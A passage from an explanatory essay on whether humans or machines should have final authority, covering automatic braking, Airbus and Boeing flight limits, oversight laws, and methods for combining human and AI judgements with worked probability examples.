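To weigh these effects, suppose that a million checks include 1,000 real dangers with an inactive driver. The other 999,000 involve no danger and no braking, but the computer falsely detects danger in 0.1% of them. Automatic braking prevents 282 more crashes than warnings do, but it also brakes needlessly 989 times when the other system would only have sounded a warning. That is about 3.5 needless brakings for each extra crash prevented, which is worthwhile unless more than about one in four needless brakings causes a comparable crash.

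Automatic braking can also start later than a warning, because it doesn't have to leave the driver time to understand the situation and react. The computer can use the extra time to collect more information and reduce false alarms.

### A driver who changes lanes

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer must detect that the driver intends to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then checks whether the lane is safe.

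The computer can give a warning, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection).

Crash prevented by a warning = detects intention × detects danger × driver heeds the warning

Crash prevented by soft protection = detects intention × detects danger × driver gives way to the stiffer wheel

Crash prevented by hard protection = detects intention × detects danger

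A driver's intention to change lanes is harder to detect than a foot on the brake, so suppose the computer recognises it 90% of the time. It again detects 95% of dangers, and 70% of drivers heed a warning. Suppose also that 85% of drivers give up the lane change when the wheel stiffens.

| Type of support | Crashes prevented | If the lane is actually free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 60% | The driver ignores an annoying sound |
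| Soft protection | 73% | The driver pushes harder and changes lanes |
| Hard protection | 86% | The driver can't change lanes |

Hard protection prevents the most crashes of this kind. But "danger" in the model refers only to traffic in the next lane. If the driver is swerving to avoid a child, hitting the other car may be the lesser harm. Hard protection that keeps the driver in the lane would still count as a success in the model, even though the car hits the child. Soft protection lets the driver's determination count as evidence. A driver who pushes against a stiff wheel may have information the computer lacks, though some will push because the resistance startles them.

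False alarms are also hard to eliminate here. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to accept more false alarms to have fewer misses. They also think it is almost impossible to find one threshold that suits every driver, since a gap that seems safe to one may seem reckless to another.

If the driver isn't trying to change lanes, a needless warning is more annoying than a needless protection. The driver hears the warning, but won't notice a stiff or blocked steering wheel without trying to turn it. The protection loses this advantage if it also makes a sound.

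### What the calculations assume

The model assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently. This assumption hardly matters in the braking example. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, both checks succeed in 94% to 95% of cases, however their errors overlap.

Whether errors are independent matters more for false alarms in the lane-change example. Suppose the computer wrongly detects an intention to change lanes in 5% of cases and wrongly judges a free lane dangerous in 2%. If the errors are independent, they occur together in 0.1% of cases. If every error about the lane coincides with one about the driver, perhaps because low sun blinds both cameras, they occur together in 2% of cases, twenty times as often.

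A more serious problem is that the computer may fail in the same situations as the driver. If a driver doesn't brake because they didn't see a grey lorry in fog, the camera may miss it too. Suppose the computer detects 95% of all dangers but only 80% of the dangers that drivers miss. Automatic braking would then prevent 79% of these crashes instead of 94%, and a warning would prevent 55% instead of 66%. Braking remains better than a warning, but a test that included many easily visible hazards would make both seem more effective than they are.

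The model also assumes that braking works whenever the computer uses it, but it may not prevent the crash on ice or if the computer reacts late. Automatic braking would still prevent more crashes than a warning if it worked more than 70% of the time it came on. That figure assumes that every driver who heeds the warning avoids the crash, which is generous to the warning, since the driver has to stop on the same ice and starts braking later.

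The assumption that drivers won't change their behaviour is the hardest to check. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt give anti-lock brakes as an example of *behavioural adaptation*, in which people respond to a safety device in ways that cancel some of its benefit. These brakes let drivers steer while braking hard, but they have not improved safety as much as expected.

With the original figures, 34% of crashes still happen with a warning and 6% with automatic braking. Drivers would have to get into such situations nearly six times as often to cancel the benefit of automatic braking, which seems unlikely. But if the computer detects only 80% of the dangers that drivers miss, doing so about twice as often would be enough.

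Japanese regulators were worried enough about drivers depending on automatic braking that, when Inagaki wrote in 2011, carmakers there sold it as a way to reduce damage, not to avoid collisions. Inagaki doubted that drivers would come to depend on emergency braking, because they rarely see it work, gain no useful free time from a system that acts for a few seconds, and would be risking their lives. This argument is convincing for the emergency itself, but a driver can also rely on the brakes in advance, by looking at a phone for the whole journey in the belief that the car will stop if necessary.

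If drivers learn from false alarms to ignore warnings, and only half still heed them, warnings prevent 47% of crashes instead of 66%.

### What drivers accept

Drivers may switch off a system they dislike. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. Drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them.

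Inagaki and Sheridan describe these experiments in more detail. The simulated computer never made a mistake about the traffic or the driver. Warnings were less effective than automatic action because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did.

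Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. That is plausible, but the situations also differ in what the driver can see. When the car brakes, a driver who looks up sees the vehicle ahead and understands why, whereas a driver whose steering suddenly has no effect may not have seen the car approaching from behind. Drivers may resist because they are surprised as much as because they lose control. An experiment could separate these causes by showing drivers the other car at the moment the steering stops responding.

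The computer was always right, so the drivers' reluctance can't have come from seeing it make mistakes. Drivers would probably be less accepting on real roads, where the computer would sometimes block a safe lane change.

This makes soft protection more attractive than it looks from the crash figures alone. In the lane-change example, hard protection prevents 86% of crashes and soft protection 73%. If more than 15% of drivers switch off the hard version and nobody switches off the soft one, the soft version prevents more crashes. Inagaki and Sheridan favour soft protection for a similar reason. It lets the machine take authority and the driver take it back.

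### Airbus and Boeing

Airliner makers disagree about whether the pilot or the software should have the last word. On modern airliners, computers relay the pilot's inputs to the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so the software can limit what the pilot does. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) compares the hard limits on Airbus aircraft with the soft limits on the Boeing 777.

An Airbus does not let the pilot exceed set limits on bank angle, speed and load. The load limit is 2.5 g, at which the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's normal weight. The structure has a 50% safety margin, so it should withstand about 3.8 g. On a Boeing 777, warnings appear and the controls become harder to move as the pilot approaches the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them. The 777 also has a switch that gives the pilot direct control, while Airbus provides no single switch of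 this kind.

Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for a pilots' union, argued for an override. He pointed out that exceeding 3.8 g may damage an aircraft, but hitting a mountain will damage it more. Supporters cited a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover. Parts of the tail broke off, but the crew landed the plane safely in San Francisco.

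John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have got into that dive. When the aircraft slowed after one engine lost power, its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to maintain speed. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every situation, but thought the limits helped against the most common fatal accidents.

An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. The software then retracts the speed brakes, applies take-off thrust and holds the nose at the best angle. Evans says that pilots lose less height this way than by flying the manoeuvre manually, and that in most accidents where a working aircraft is flown into the ground, about 100 feet would have made the difference between life and death.

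Rogers suggested a button that would allow 3 g at the first press and 3.5 g at the second. Lauber objected that the extra load could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that there were no data to base training on.

The button would help only at fairly high speeds. The lift a wing can produce rises with the square of the speed, so the highest load an aircraft can reach before it stalls is roughly (speed / stall speed)². An aircraft approaching a runway at 1.3 times its stall speed can reach only about 1.7 g, well below the Airbus limit. It needs about 1.6 times its stall speed to reach 2.5 g and nearly 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. The override would therefore not help a pilot who sees a hill during a slow approach, but it might help one in a fast dive.

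The China Airlines case supports both sides. The crew needed more than 2.5 g to pull out of the dive, but they were in it because they had not noticed that the autopilot was reaching its limit. Sheridan and Nadler link the event to fatigue and a lack of instrument indications. The dispute also rests on what might have happened in single cases. Hard limits prevent some accidents without anyone knowing, but if they ever caused one, it would be widely reported. The arguments that Evans reports include no comparison of accident rates between the two designs.

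The software's limits also depend on accurate information. If a sensor is faulty, a hard limit can stop the pilot from doing exactly what is needed, so the case for hard limits depends on the software detecting the fault and lifting the limit. Degani also observed, in Sheridan and Nadler's summary, that such protection is complex to design and should not be assumed to provide full safety.

### What the law requires

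Laws on human control might seem to settle who has the last word, but the main ones leave much of the question open.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan observed in 2012 that automatic braking would not be permissible if the human always had to be in control. Since 2016, the amended convention has accepted driver-assistance systems that comply with the UN's vehicle regulations, as well as other systems that the driver can override or switch off. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to satisfy the requirement that a vehicle have a driver, if the system complies with the relevant technical rules and national law.

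An override is therefore only one way to comply with the convention. The UN regulation on automated motorway driving, for example, lets a car keep control when the driver takes the wheel, until the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as setting priorities for emergency services, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

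Article 14 favours human final authority, since it requires a way to override or stop the system. But it doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum time for intervening. A stop button may comply even if most people couldn't press it in time in an emergency, though a regulator could reasonably question whether that is effective oversight. The article also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, or to systems made only for military use. Most of the machines discussed so far therefore fall outside it.

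The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon. The weapon may then select and attack targets without further human input.

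Senior officials must normally review such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against fast or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they do not target people. It therefore requires less prior review in some of the cases where the operator has the least time to stop a machine that is acting by itself.

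International aviation rules give the pilot in command "final authority" over the aircraft. Yet regulators also certify Airbus aircraft whose software blocks some of the pilot's commands. The captain's legal authority is mainly over other people, such as the crew and passengers, and does not include a right to exceed every limit built into the aircraft.

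## Can the two judgements be combined instead of choosing one?

Giving one party the final decision means ignoring the other's information. A system can instead use both judgements to work out which answer is more likely to be right in each case.

### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose the commander and the drone each classify a shape in the water as a swimmer or a log, and the shape is equally likely to be either. The commander is right 80% of the time, the drone is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

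| | Drone right | Drone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Commander right** | 72% | 8% |
| **Commander wrong** | 18% | 2% |

The human and the drone disagree in 26% of cases (18% + 8%), and the drone is right in 69% of those (18/26). When they agree, they are right 97% of the time (72/74).

A rule that uses only these averages should therefore follow the drone in every disagreement. The team is then right 90% of the time, which is no better than the drone alone.

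To do better, the system needs information about the particular case. Suppose the drone's confidence in this classification is only 60%, while the commander's is 80%, and both are calibrated. The probability that the commander is right and the drone wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Given that they disagree, the commander is therefore right with a probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, although the drone is the better judge overall.

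Researchers have developed several ways to use such information. Four of them differ in what they need to know and how they fail.

| Method | Inputs | Rule | Time needed during the mission | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following the more confident party | Both answers, with a confidence for each | Take the answer with the higher confidence | The person's answer and rating | One party's confidence is too high |
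| Bayesian combination | The same, plus the base rate and a record of past errors | Calculate which answer best explains both judgements | The same, plus a calculation prepared in advance | The parties share errors that the model ignores |
| Learned deferral | The case itself, plus past cases with known answers | Send the case to the party that will probably judge it better | Almost none, unless the case goes to the person | The person or the conditions have changed |
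| Running trust score | Both answers, plus each party's recent results | Give more weight to the party with the better record | The person's answer, but results may arrive much later | The score lags behind the party's real performance |

### Following the more confident party

The system collects both answers and takes the one with the higher confidence. Suppose the drone is 97.5% confident in 80% of cases and 60% confident in the rest, which averages 90%. The commander is right 80% of the time in both groups. If the system follows the drone in the first group and the commander in the second, it is right 94% of the time (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.8).

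The four-point gain depends on the commander still being right 80% of the time when the drone is unsure. But a shape that is unclear to the drone may be unclear to a person too. If the commander is right in only half of these cases, the team is right 88% of the time, which is worse than the drone alone.

It can even do worse than both parties, although both are perfectly calibrated. The following invented record of 35 sightings shows how:

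| Commander's answer | Drone's answer | What it was | Sightings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer, 90% | Swimmer, 90% | Swimmer | 27 |
| Swimmer, 90% | Log, 60% | Log | 3 |
| Log, 60% | Swimmer, 90% | Log | 3 |
| Log, 60% | Log, 60% | Swimmer | 2 |

The commander answers "swimmer" with 90% confidence 30 times and is right 27 times, and answers "log" with 60% confidence five times and is right three times. The drone's record is the same. Each is right in 30 of the 35 cases, but following whichever is more confident gives only 27 right answers, because the more confident one is wrong in all six disagreements.

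Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this problem is general. Among fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, the only ones that never do worse than the weaker party are those that essentially always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities can therefore do worse than the weaker party, and so can taking a majority vote. This is because a calibrated party that is 90% confident is right nine times in ten on average, but not necessarily that often when the other party disagrees.

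The theorem has one exception. It is safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and allowing the other to override only obvious mistakes. In practice, nobody is completely certain in the mathematical sense, so even this arrangement carries some risk.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. My table is contrived, and anyone with the whole table could see that every disagreement was about a log. A system can use such patterns if it learns how the two parties' answers are related, but not if it is given only their two confidences.

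### Bayesian combination

Bayesian combination treats each party's judgement as evidence. It is easiest to calculate with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the parties' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the rule is:

combined odds = commander's odds × drone's odds / odds from the base rate

In the earlier disagreement, the commander's odds for a swimmer are 4 (80% to 20%) and the drone's are 2/3 (40% to 60%). Swimmers and logs are equally common, so the base-rate odds are 1 and the combined odds are 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, or 73%, as before. When the two possible answers are equally common, this method always picks the same answer as the more confident party, but it also gives the probability that the answer is right.

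The base rate can change the result greatly. Suppose only one shape in ten is a swimmer, so the base-rate odds are 1/9, and both parties have already taken this into account. The combined odds are then 4 × 2/3 × 9 = 24, or 96% for a swimmer. Although the drone's label is "log", its 40% for a swimmer is four times the base rate, so both parties have found evidence of a swimmer.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, combining the judgements can produce one that neither party proposed. For example, the commander might give 50% to a log, 40% to a plastic dummy and 10% to a swimmer, while the drone gives 50% to a swimmer, 40% to a dummy and 10% to a log. If all three are equally common, multiplying the two probabilities for each object and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 62%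 for a dummy and 19% for each of the others.

A commander with ten seconds can't rate every possibility. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that needs only one answer from the person and a confidence of low, medium or high. The machine gives a probability for every category. The model works as follows:

1. It starts with images whose correct labels are known, together with the human and machine answers.
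2. From these, it estimates how well each party separates the right label from the wrong ones, and how the person's ratings relate to being right.
3. It also estimates how strongly the two parties' judgements are correlated, so that it doesn't count shared evidence twice.
4. For a new image, it calculates how probable each label is, given both answers.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 noisy images in 16 categories, such as boats, bears and ovens. A group of 145 people made nearly 29,000 classifications, and five neural networks classified the same images. People and networks tended to make different mistakes. The estimated correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person paired with a network therefore often did better than two people or two networks, even when one member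 of the pair was weaker. But the two had to be fairly close in accuracy, and adding the weakest network did not always help a person more than adding a second person.

Confidence ratings from the machine helped more than ratings from the person. On the noisiest images, the full model, which used both, was right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's ratings and to 70.1% without the machine's. If giving a rating takes the commander two extra seconds, a gain of one percentage point may not justify the delay.

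The system can then use just the person's label. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, presents methods for combining such a label with a model's probabilities. A *confusion matrix* records how often a person gives each label to each kind of object. Suppose the commander has labelled 80% of logs and 10% of swimmers as "log". An answer of "log" then divides the odds that the object is a swimmer rather than a log by eight. If the drone is 90% confident in a swimmer, its odds are 9, and the combined odds are 9/8, which is a probability of 53%. The system should then get another look.

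The calculation also has to be fast enough. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) replaced the Bayesian model with a logistic regression. It counts confidence in one answer as positive and confidence in the other as negative, multiplies each party's number by a weight learned from past cases, and adds the results. The sign of the total gives the answer. On their data, the regression took seconds on a desktop computer, while they put the Bayesian model at 12 to 13 days. Those times are for a whole analysis, not a single decision, but a live system would have to do most of the Bayesian work beforehand.

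Yáñez and colleagues tried their method on a task in which language models did better than experts. Each of the 100 test cases paired a study's real summary with a version whose results had been altered, and the task was to identify the real one. The researchers used three models and 171 neuroscientists, each of whom judged only three of the cases. Adding a human to any team of models improved its accuracy. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer helped reliably. The researchers had avoided the best available models because a vastly superior partner might leave a person with nothing to add.

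### Learned deferral

With *learned deferral*, a program decides which cases go to the person and which the machine handles alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes this delegation from combining two judgements, because only one party produces the final answer.

To build such a system, developers collect past cases with the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. They train a program to predict from the case itself who is more likely to be right. During the mission, the program makes this prediction for each new case before the person looks at it.

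In the earlier weather example, 90% of the drone's sightings came in clear weather, where it was right 99% of the time, and the rest came in mist, where it was right 59% of the time. Suppose the commander is right in 75% of the misty cases. If the drone sends the commander only the misty cases, which are one sighting in ten, the team is right 96.6% of the time, compared with 95% for the drone alone.

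Whether the drone should defer depends on the deadline. If an unanswered request would leave the drone no time to act, deferring a misty case succeeds only when the commander answers in time and is right. Deferring is then the better choice only if the chance of an answer in time is more than 79% (0.59/0.75). With the response times from the earlier waiting example, 71% of people answer within 5 seconds and 91% within 7. The drone should therefore decide the case itself if it can wait only 5 seconds, and defer if it can wait 7. A program trained on unhurried answers would defer with either deadline.

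Learned deferral avoids the limit that Peng and colleagues proved because it uses data on how the parties perform on the same cases. Somebody has to collect those data, including the commander's answers to sightings that the drone could have handled alone. The data also become outdated. If a tired commander is right in only half the misty cases, deferral lowers the team's accuracy to 94.1%, below that of the drone alone. Even with good data, practical systems have to approximate the best way to divide the cases. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving gains over both parties through deferral is computationally infeasible in general.

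### Running trust scores

A running trust score does not need a large set of past cases, because the system updates it during the mission. The ladder of trust by Baber and colleagues used such scores to decide who gets a task, but a system can also use them to weight opinions. A simple version updates the score after each decision whose result is known:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result

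The result is 1 if the party was right and 0 if it was wrong. To combine two judgements, the system multiplies each party's probability by its score, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the scores. Suppose the commander has a score of 0.8 and puts the probability that a shape is a swimmer at 80%, while the drone has a score of 0.9 and puts it at 40%. The weighted average is 59%, so the system treats the shape as a swimmer even though the drone has the higher score.

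If only two parties are involved and they give only yes-or-no answers, weighting the answers is pointless, because the party with the higher score decides every disagreement, however small the difference in scores.

The more of the old score the system keeps at each step, the more slowly it reacts. Suppose a drone with a score of 0.90 flies into mist, where it is right 59% of the time. If the system keeps 90% of the old score at each step, then on average the drone's score falls below the commander's 0.80 after four known results. If it keeps 98%, this takes 20. The faster version is also more sensitive to bad luck, since two errors in a row lower a good drone's score from 0.90 to 0.73.

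The score should come with a measure of how much evidence supports it. A drone that was right in 9 of 10 cases could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it was right in 90 of 100, the range is about 82% to 95%.

Results may arrive too late to help, or not at all. If the commander overrules the drone and sends it onward, the team may never find out whether the shape was a swimmer. The drone's low score can then persist, as can that of a commander whom the drone has stopped consulting. The team could reduce this problem by later sending another drone to check some rejected sightings.

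### Shared errors, false confidence and new conditions

If the commander and the drone tend to make the same mistakes, even a perfect referee can't help much. In the next table, their accuracies are still 80% and 90%, but they are wrong together more often.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| They disagree | 26% | 14% |
| Drone is right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
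| They are right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Best possible accuracy if a referee always picks the right side | 98% | 92% |

When the commander and the drone share errors, the commander corrects the drone in only 2% of cases, so a referee who always picked the better judgement would add two percentage points to the drone's accuracy, compared with eight when errors are independent.

People may also overestimate how much a second opinion adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the new information in an AI's advice from the distortion caused by using it badly. A person who used the advice perfectly could never do worse for having it, but someone who ignores the overlap between their own knowledge and the AI's, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, can become too sure. For example, suppose the commander and the drone each put the probability of a swimmer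 at 80%. The combined probability is 94% if their evidence is independent, but still 80% if they judged the same evidence in the same way.

Wrong confidence can do even more damage than shared errors. Suppose that in mist the drone is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time, while the commander is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. Following the more confident party means following the drone, although the commander is right in 73% of their disagreements. Bayesian combination also favours the drone, giving it an 83% chance of being right when they disagree, although the true figure is 27%.

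A team can still choose the wrong judgement when an AI's confidence is calibrated on average. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some sets of questions, an AI's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. A drone that reported 90% confidence in every classification and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the team could not use its confidence to tell when to prefer the commander's judgement.

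All four methods depend on past data, so they can fail when conditions change. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore asks when a combination would beat both parties across a range of plausible values for the AI's quality. On the river, the system might only have evidence that the drone's accuracy in this weather is between 59% and 90%. If the commander is right 80% of the time overall, then when the two disagree, the commander is right at least 31% of the time and the drone at least 26%. Both guarantees are weak, so the system would do better to get more information or choose a reversible action.

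### Do real teams beat their better member?

A team that does better than the person alone may still do worse than the machine alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* or *synergy* when a team does better than both.

In experiments, human-AI teams have not, on average, outperformed the better of their two members. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better member by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result depended heavily on which member was stronger. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better.

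That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

Dividing a task between the person and the machine was associated with better results, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

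Results varied widely between the experiments behind both averages. The averages also use a slightly unfair standard, because picking the better member after seeing the scores favours whichever one was lucky. Many of the tasks were also unlike a river rescue. The 2024 analysis included predicting house prices and writing code, which don't require an answer within seconds.

One reply to the 2024 analysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), stresses that people need to learn how to work with the AI. This is plausible because a person who never finds out which answers were right can't learn when to overrule the machine. The people in the experiments by Steyvers and by Yáñez didn't need that skill because a formula combined the answers for them. This may partly explain the better results.

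Some teams perform better than either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model scored about 10% higher than the people or the model alone, whichever scored higher.

Campagner and colleagues looked at what separates success from failure in seven medical studies. Clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. I calculated the last two columns from the published counts.

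| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Disagreements in which clinicians kept their answer | Clinicians right when they kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
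| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |

Only the last three teams beat both members. Campagner and colleagues prove a condition for this, assuming that the team always accepts an answer both members agree on. The person must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the team follows the person, and the machine must be right in more than half of those where the team follows the machine. In the first four studies, the clinicians were right less than half the time when they kept their own answer.

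Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they would have done better to accept the AI's more often. Answering first may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

The gains may not come entirely from the AI either. In the study of colorectal lesions, the clinicians sometimes changed their answer even when the AI agreed with it. They abandoned an incorrect answer this way 245 times and a correct one 173 times. They evidently reconsidered some cases for other reasons, and a second look can help by itself.

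### Battle managers in Las Vegas

In 2025, the US Air Force tested human-machine teams on a task with more time pressure. In an experiment called DASH 2, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six industry teams and one military team first watched crews work without help, then spent two weeks building software to assist them. The final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the software.

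The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as the human crews. One program's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and according to the article, a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%.

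These results show that the software was fast, but not that crews using it made better decisions than either the crews or the software alone. To show that, the Air Force would have to report the accuracy of the crews with the software, the crews alone, and the software alone. The 90% claim also describes what would have happened if the developers had made a correction in time, which they did not.

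Having so many options is less useful than it sounds. At 6,000 an hour, a new option appears every 0.6 seconds, much faster than anyone can judge it. If three in ten are invalid, as with the program that needed adjusting, the crew also has to find the invalid ones. The software would help more if it presented a few good options that differed in important ways.

The organisation that ran the experiment also reported the results. The article, by Debora Henley of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, quotes only officers who took part or help to run the programme, and it describes the results as initial. An Air Force research unit collected data on performance and workload, which could provide a better test if the unit published them in detail.

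### Third opinions and compromises

If the commander and the drone disagree and there is time, the system can ask a third party. If the third party is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, following the majority raises accuracy from the drone's 90% to 92.8%. The third party is needed only in the 26% of cases where the first two disagree.

The value of the third opinion depends on who or what gives it. If it comes from a deputy who makes exactly the same mistakes as the commander, the two will always outvote the drone, and accuracy will fall to 80%. Real people are not that similar, but Steyvers and colleagues found that two people's judgements were much more strongly correlated than those of a person and a machine. A thermal camera may therefore be a better tie-breaker than another person watching the same video, and it will probably give a result sooner.

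If there is no time for a third opinion, a cautious compromise may be possible. When the commander wants to fly on and the drone's software keeps it hovering, the drone can mark the position and come back a few minutes later. When a driver and a car disagree about a shape on the road, slowing down a little gives both more time to identify it. These compromises work because they do little harm whichever side is right.

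Estimates are easier to combine than actions. Suppose the commander expects the boat after 170 seconds, give or take 20, and the drone's estimate is 200 seconds, give or take 10. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/20² and 1/10², which gives 20% and 80%. The combined estimate is 194 seconds, give or take 9. The swimmer in the first example could stay afloat for 180 seconds, so if the errors are also normally distributed, the boat has about a 94% chance of arriving too late. The combined estimate therefore clearly supports dropping the device.

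Averaging the decisions would make no sense, because the drone either drops the device or doesn't. Averaging can even cause harm when the middle course is the dangerous one. If one party steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average course hits the tree.

When two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height, a crew that averages "climb" and "descend" stays level, in the path of the other aircraft. At Überlingen, the Tupolev would have been safe if it had stayed level, but only because the Boeing was descending. If both had stayed level, they would have collided at 36,000 feet. Each crew has to carry out one instruction completely, and both crews' instructions have to come from the same source.

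## How are such teams measured and tested?

Designers need to know whether the person in a team improves its decisions. The machine's accuracy doesn't measure this because it leaves the person out, and the team's final accuracy doesn't separate the errors the person corrected from the ones they introduced.

In an invented example, a drone classifies 1,000 shapes as swimmers or logs and gets 900 right. The commander overrides it 60 times, correcting 24 errors and introducing 36, so the team gets 888 right, 12 fewer than the drone alone. A commander who overrode the drone only 12 times, always wrongly, would also end up with 888. But the first commander can spot some of the drone's errors and needs to choose overrides better, while the second has shown no ability to spot them.

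### The reliance table

To tell these commanders apart, evaluators can sort each decision by whether the machine was right and whether the person accepted its answer. For the first commander, the table looks like this:

| | Drone right (900 cases) | Drone wrong (100 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Commander accepts** | Correct acceptance: 864 | Wrong acceptance: 76 |
| **Commander overrides** | Wrong override: 36 | Correct override: 24 |

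The commander corrects 24% of the drone's errors and overturns only 4% of its right answers. The overrides still do more harm than good because the drone is right nine times as often as it is wrong. To break even, the commander would have to correct 36% of the errors or overturn fewer than 3% of the right answers.

This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If the 24 corrected errors were swimmers labelled as logs and the 36 new ones were logs labelled as swimmers, the overrides would be worthwhile as long as a missed swimmer was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore count misses and false alarms separately.

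### What would the person have decided alone?

A commander who accepts the drone's answer may have reached the same answer independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures of reliance don't distinguish such agreement from reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares the final decision with the one the person made before seeing the advice.

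Suppose the commander first judges all 1,000 shapes alone and gets 820 right. The commander and the drone are both right in 760 cases and both wrong in 40. In the other 200 they disagree, and the commander then sees the drone's answer:

| First answers | Cases | Commander keeps own answer | Commander switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commander right, drone wrong | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Commander wrong, drone right | 140 | 36 | 104 |

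*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses three measures for cases where the person and the machine disagree. The *switch rate* is how often the person adopts the machine's answer, here 70% (140 of 200). *Over-reliance* is how often the person switches when the machine is wrong, here 60% (36 of 60). *Under-reliance* is how often the person refuses to switch when the machine is right, here 26% (36 of 140).

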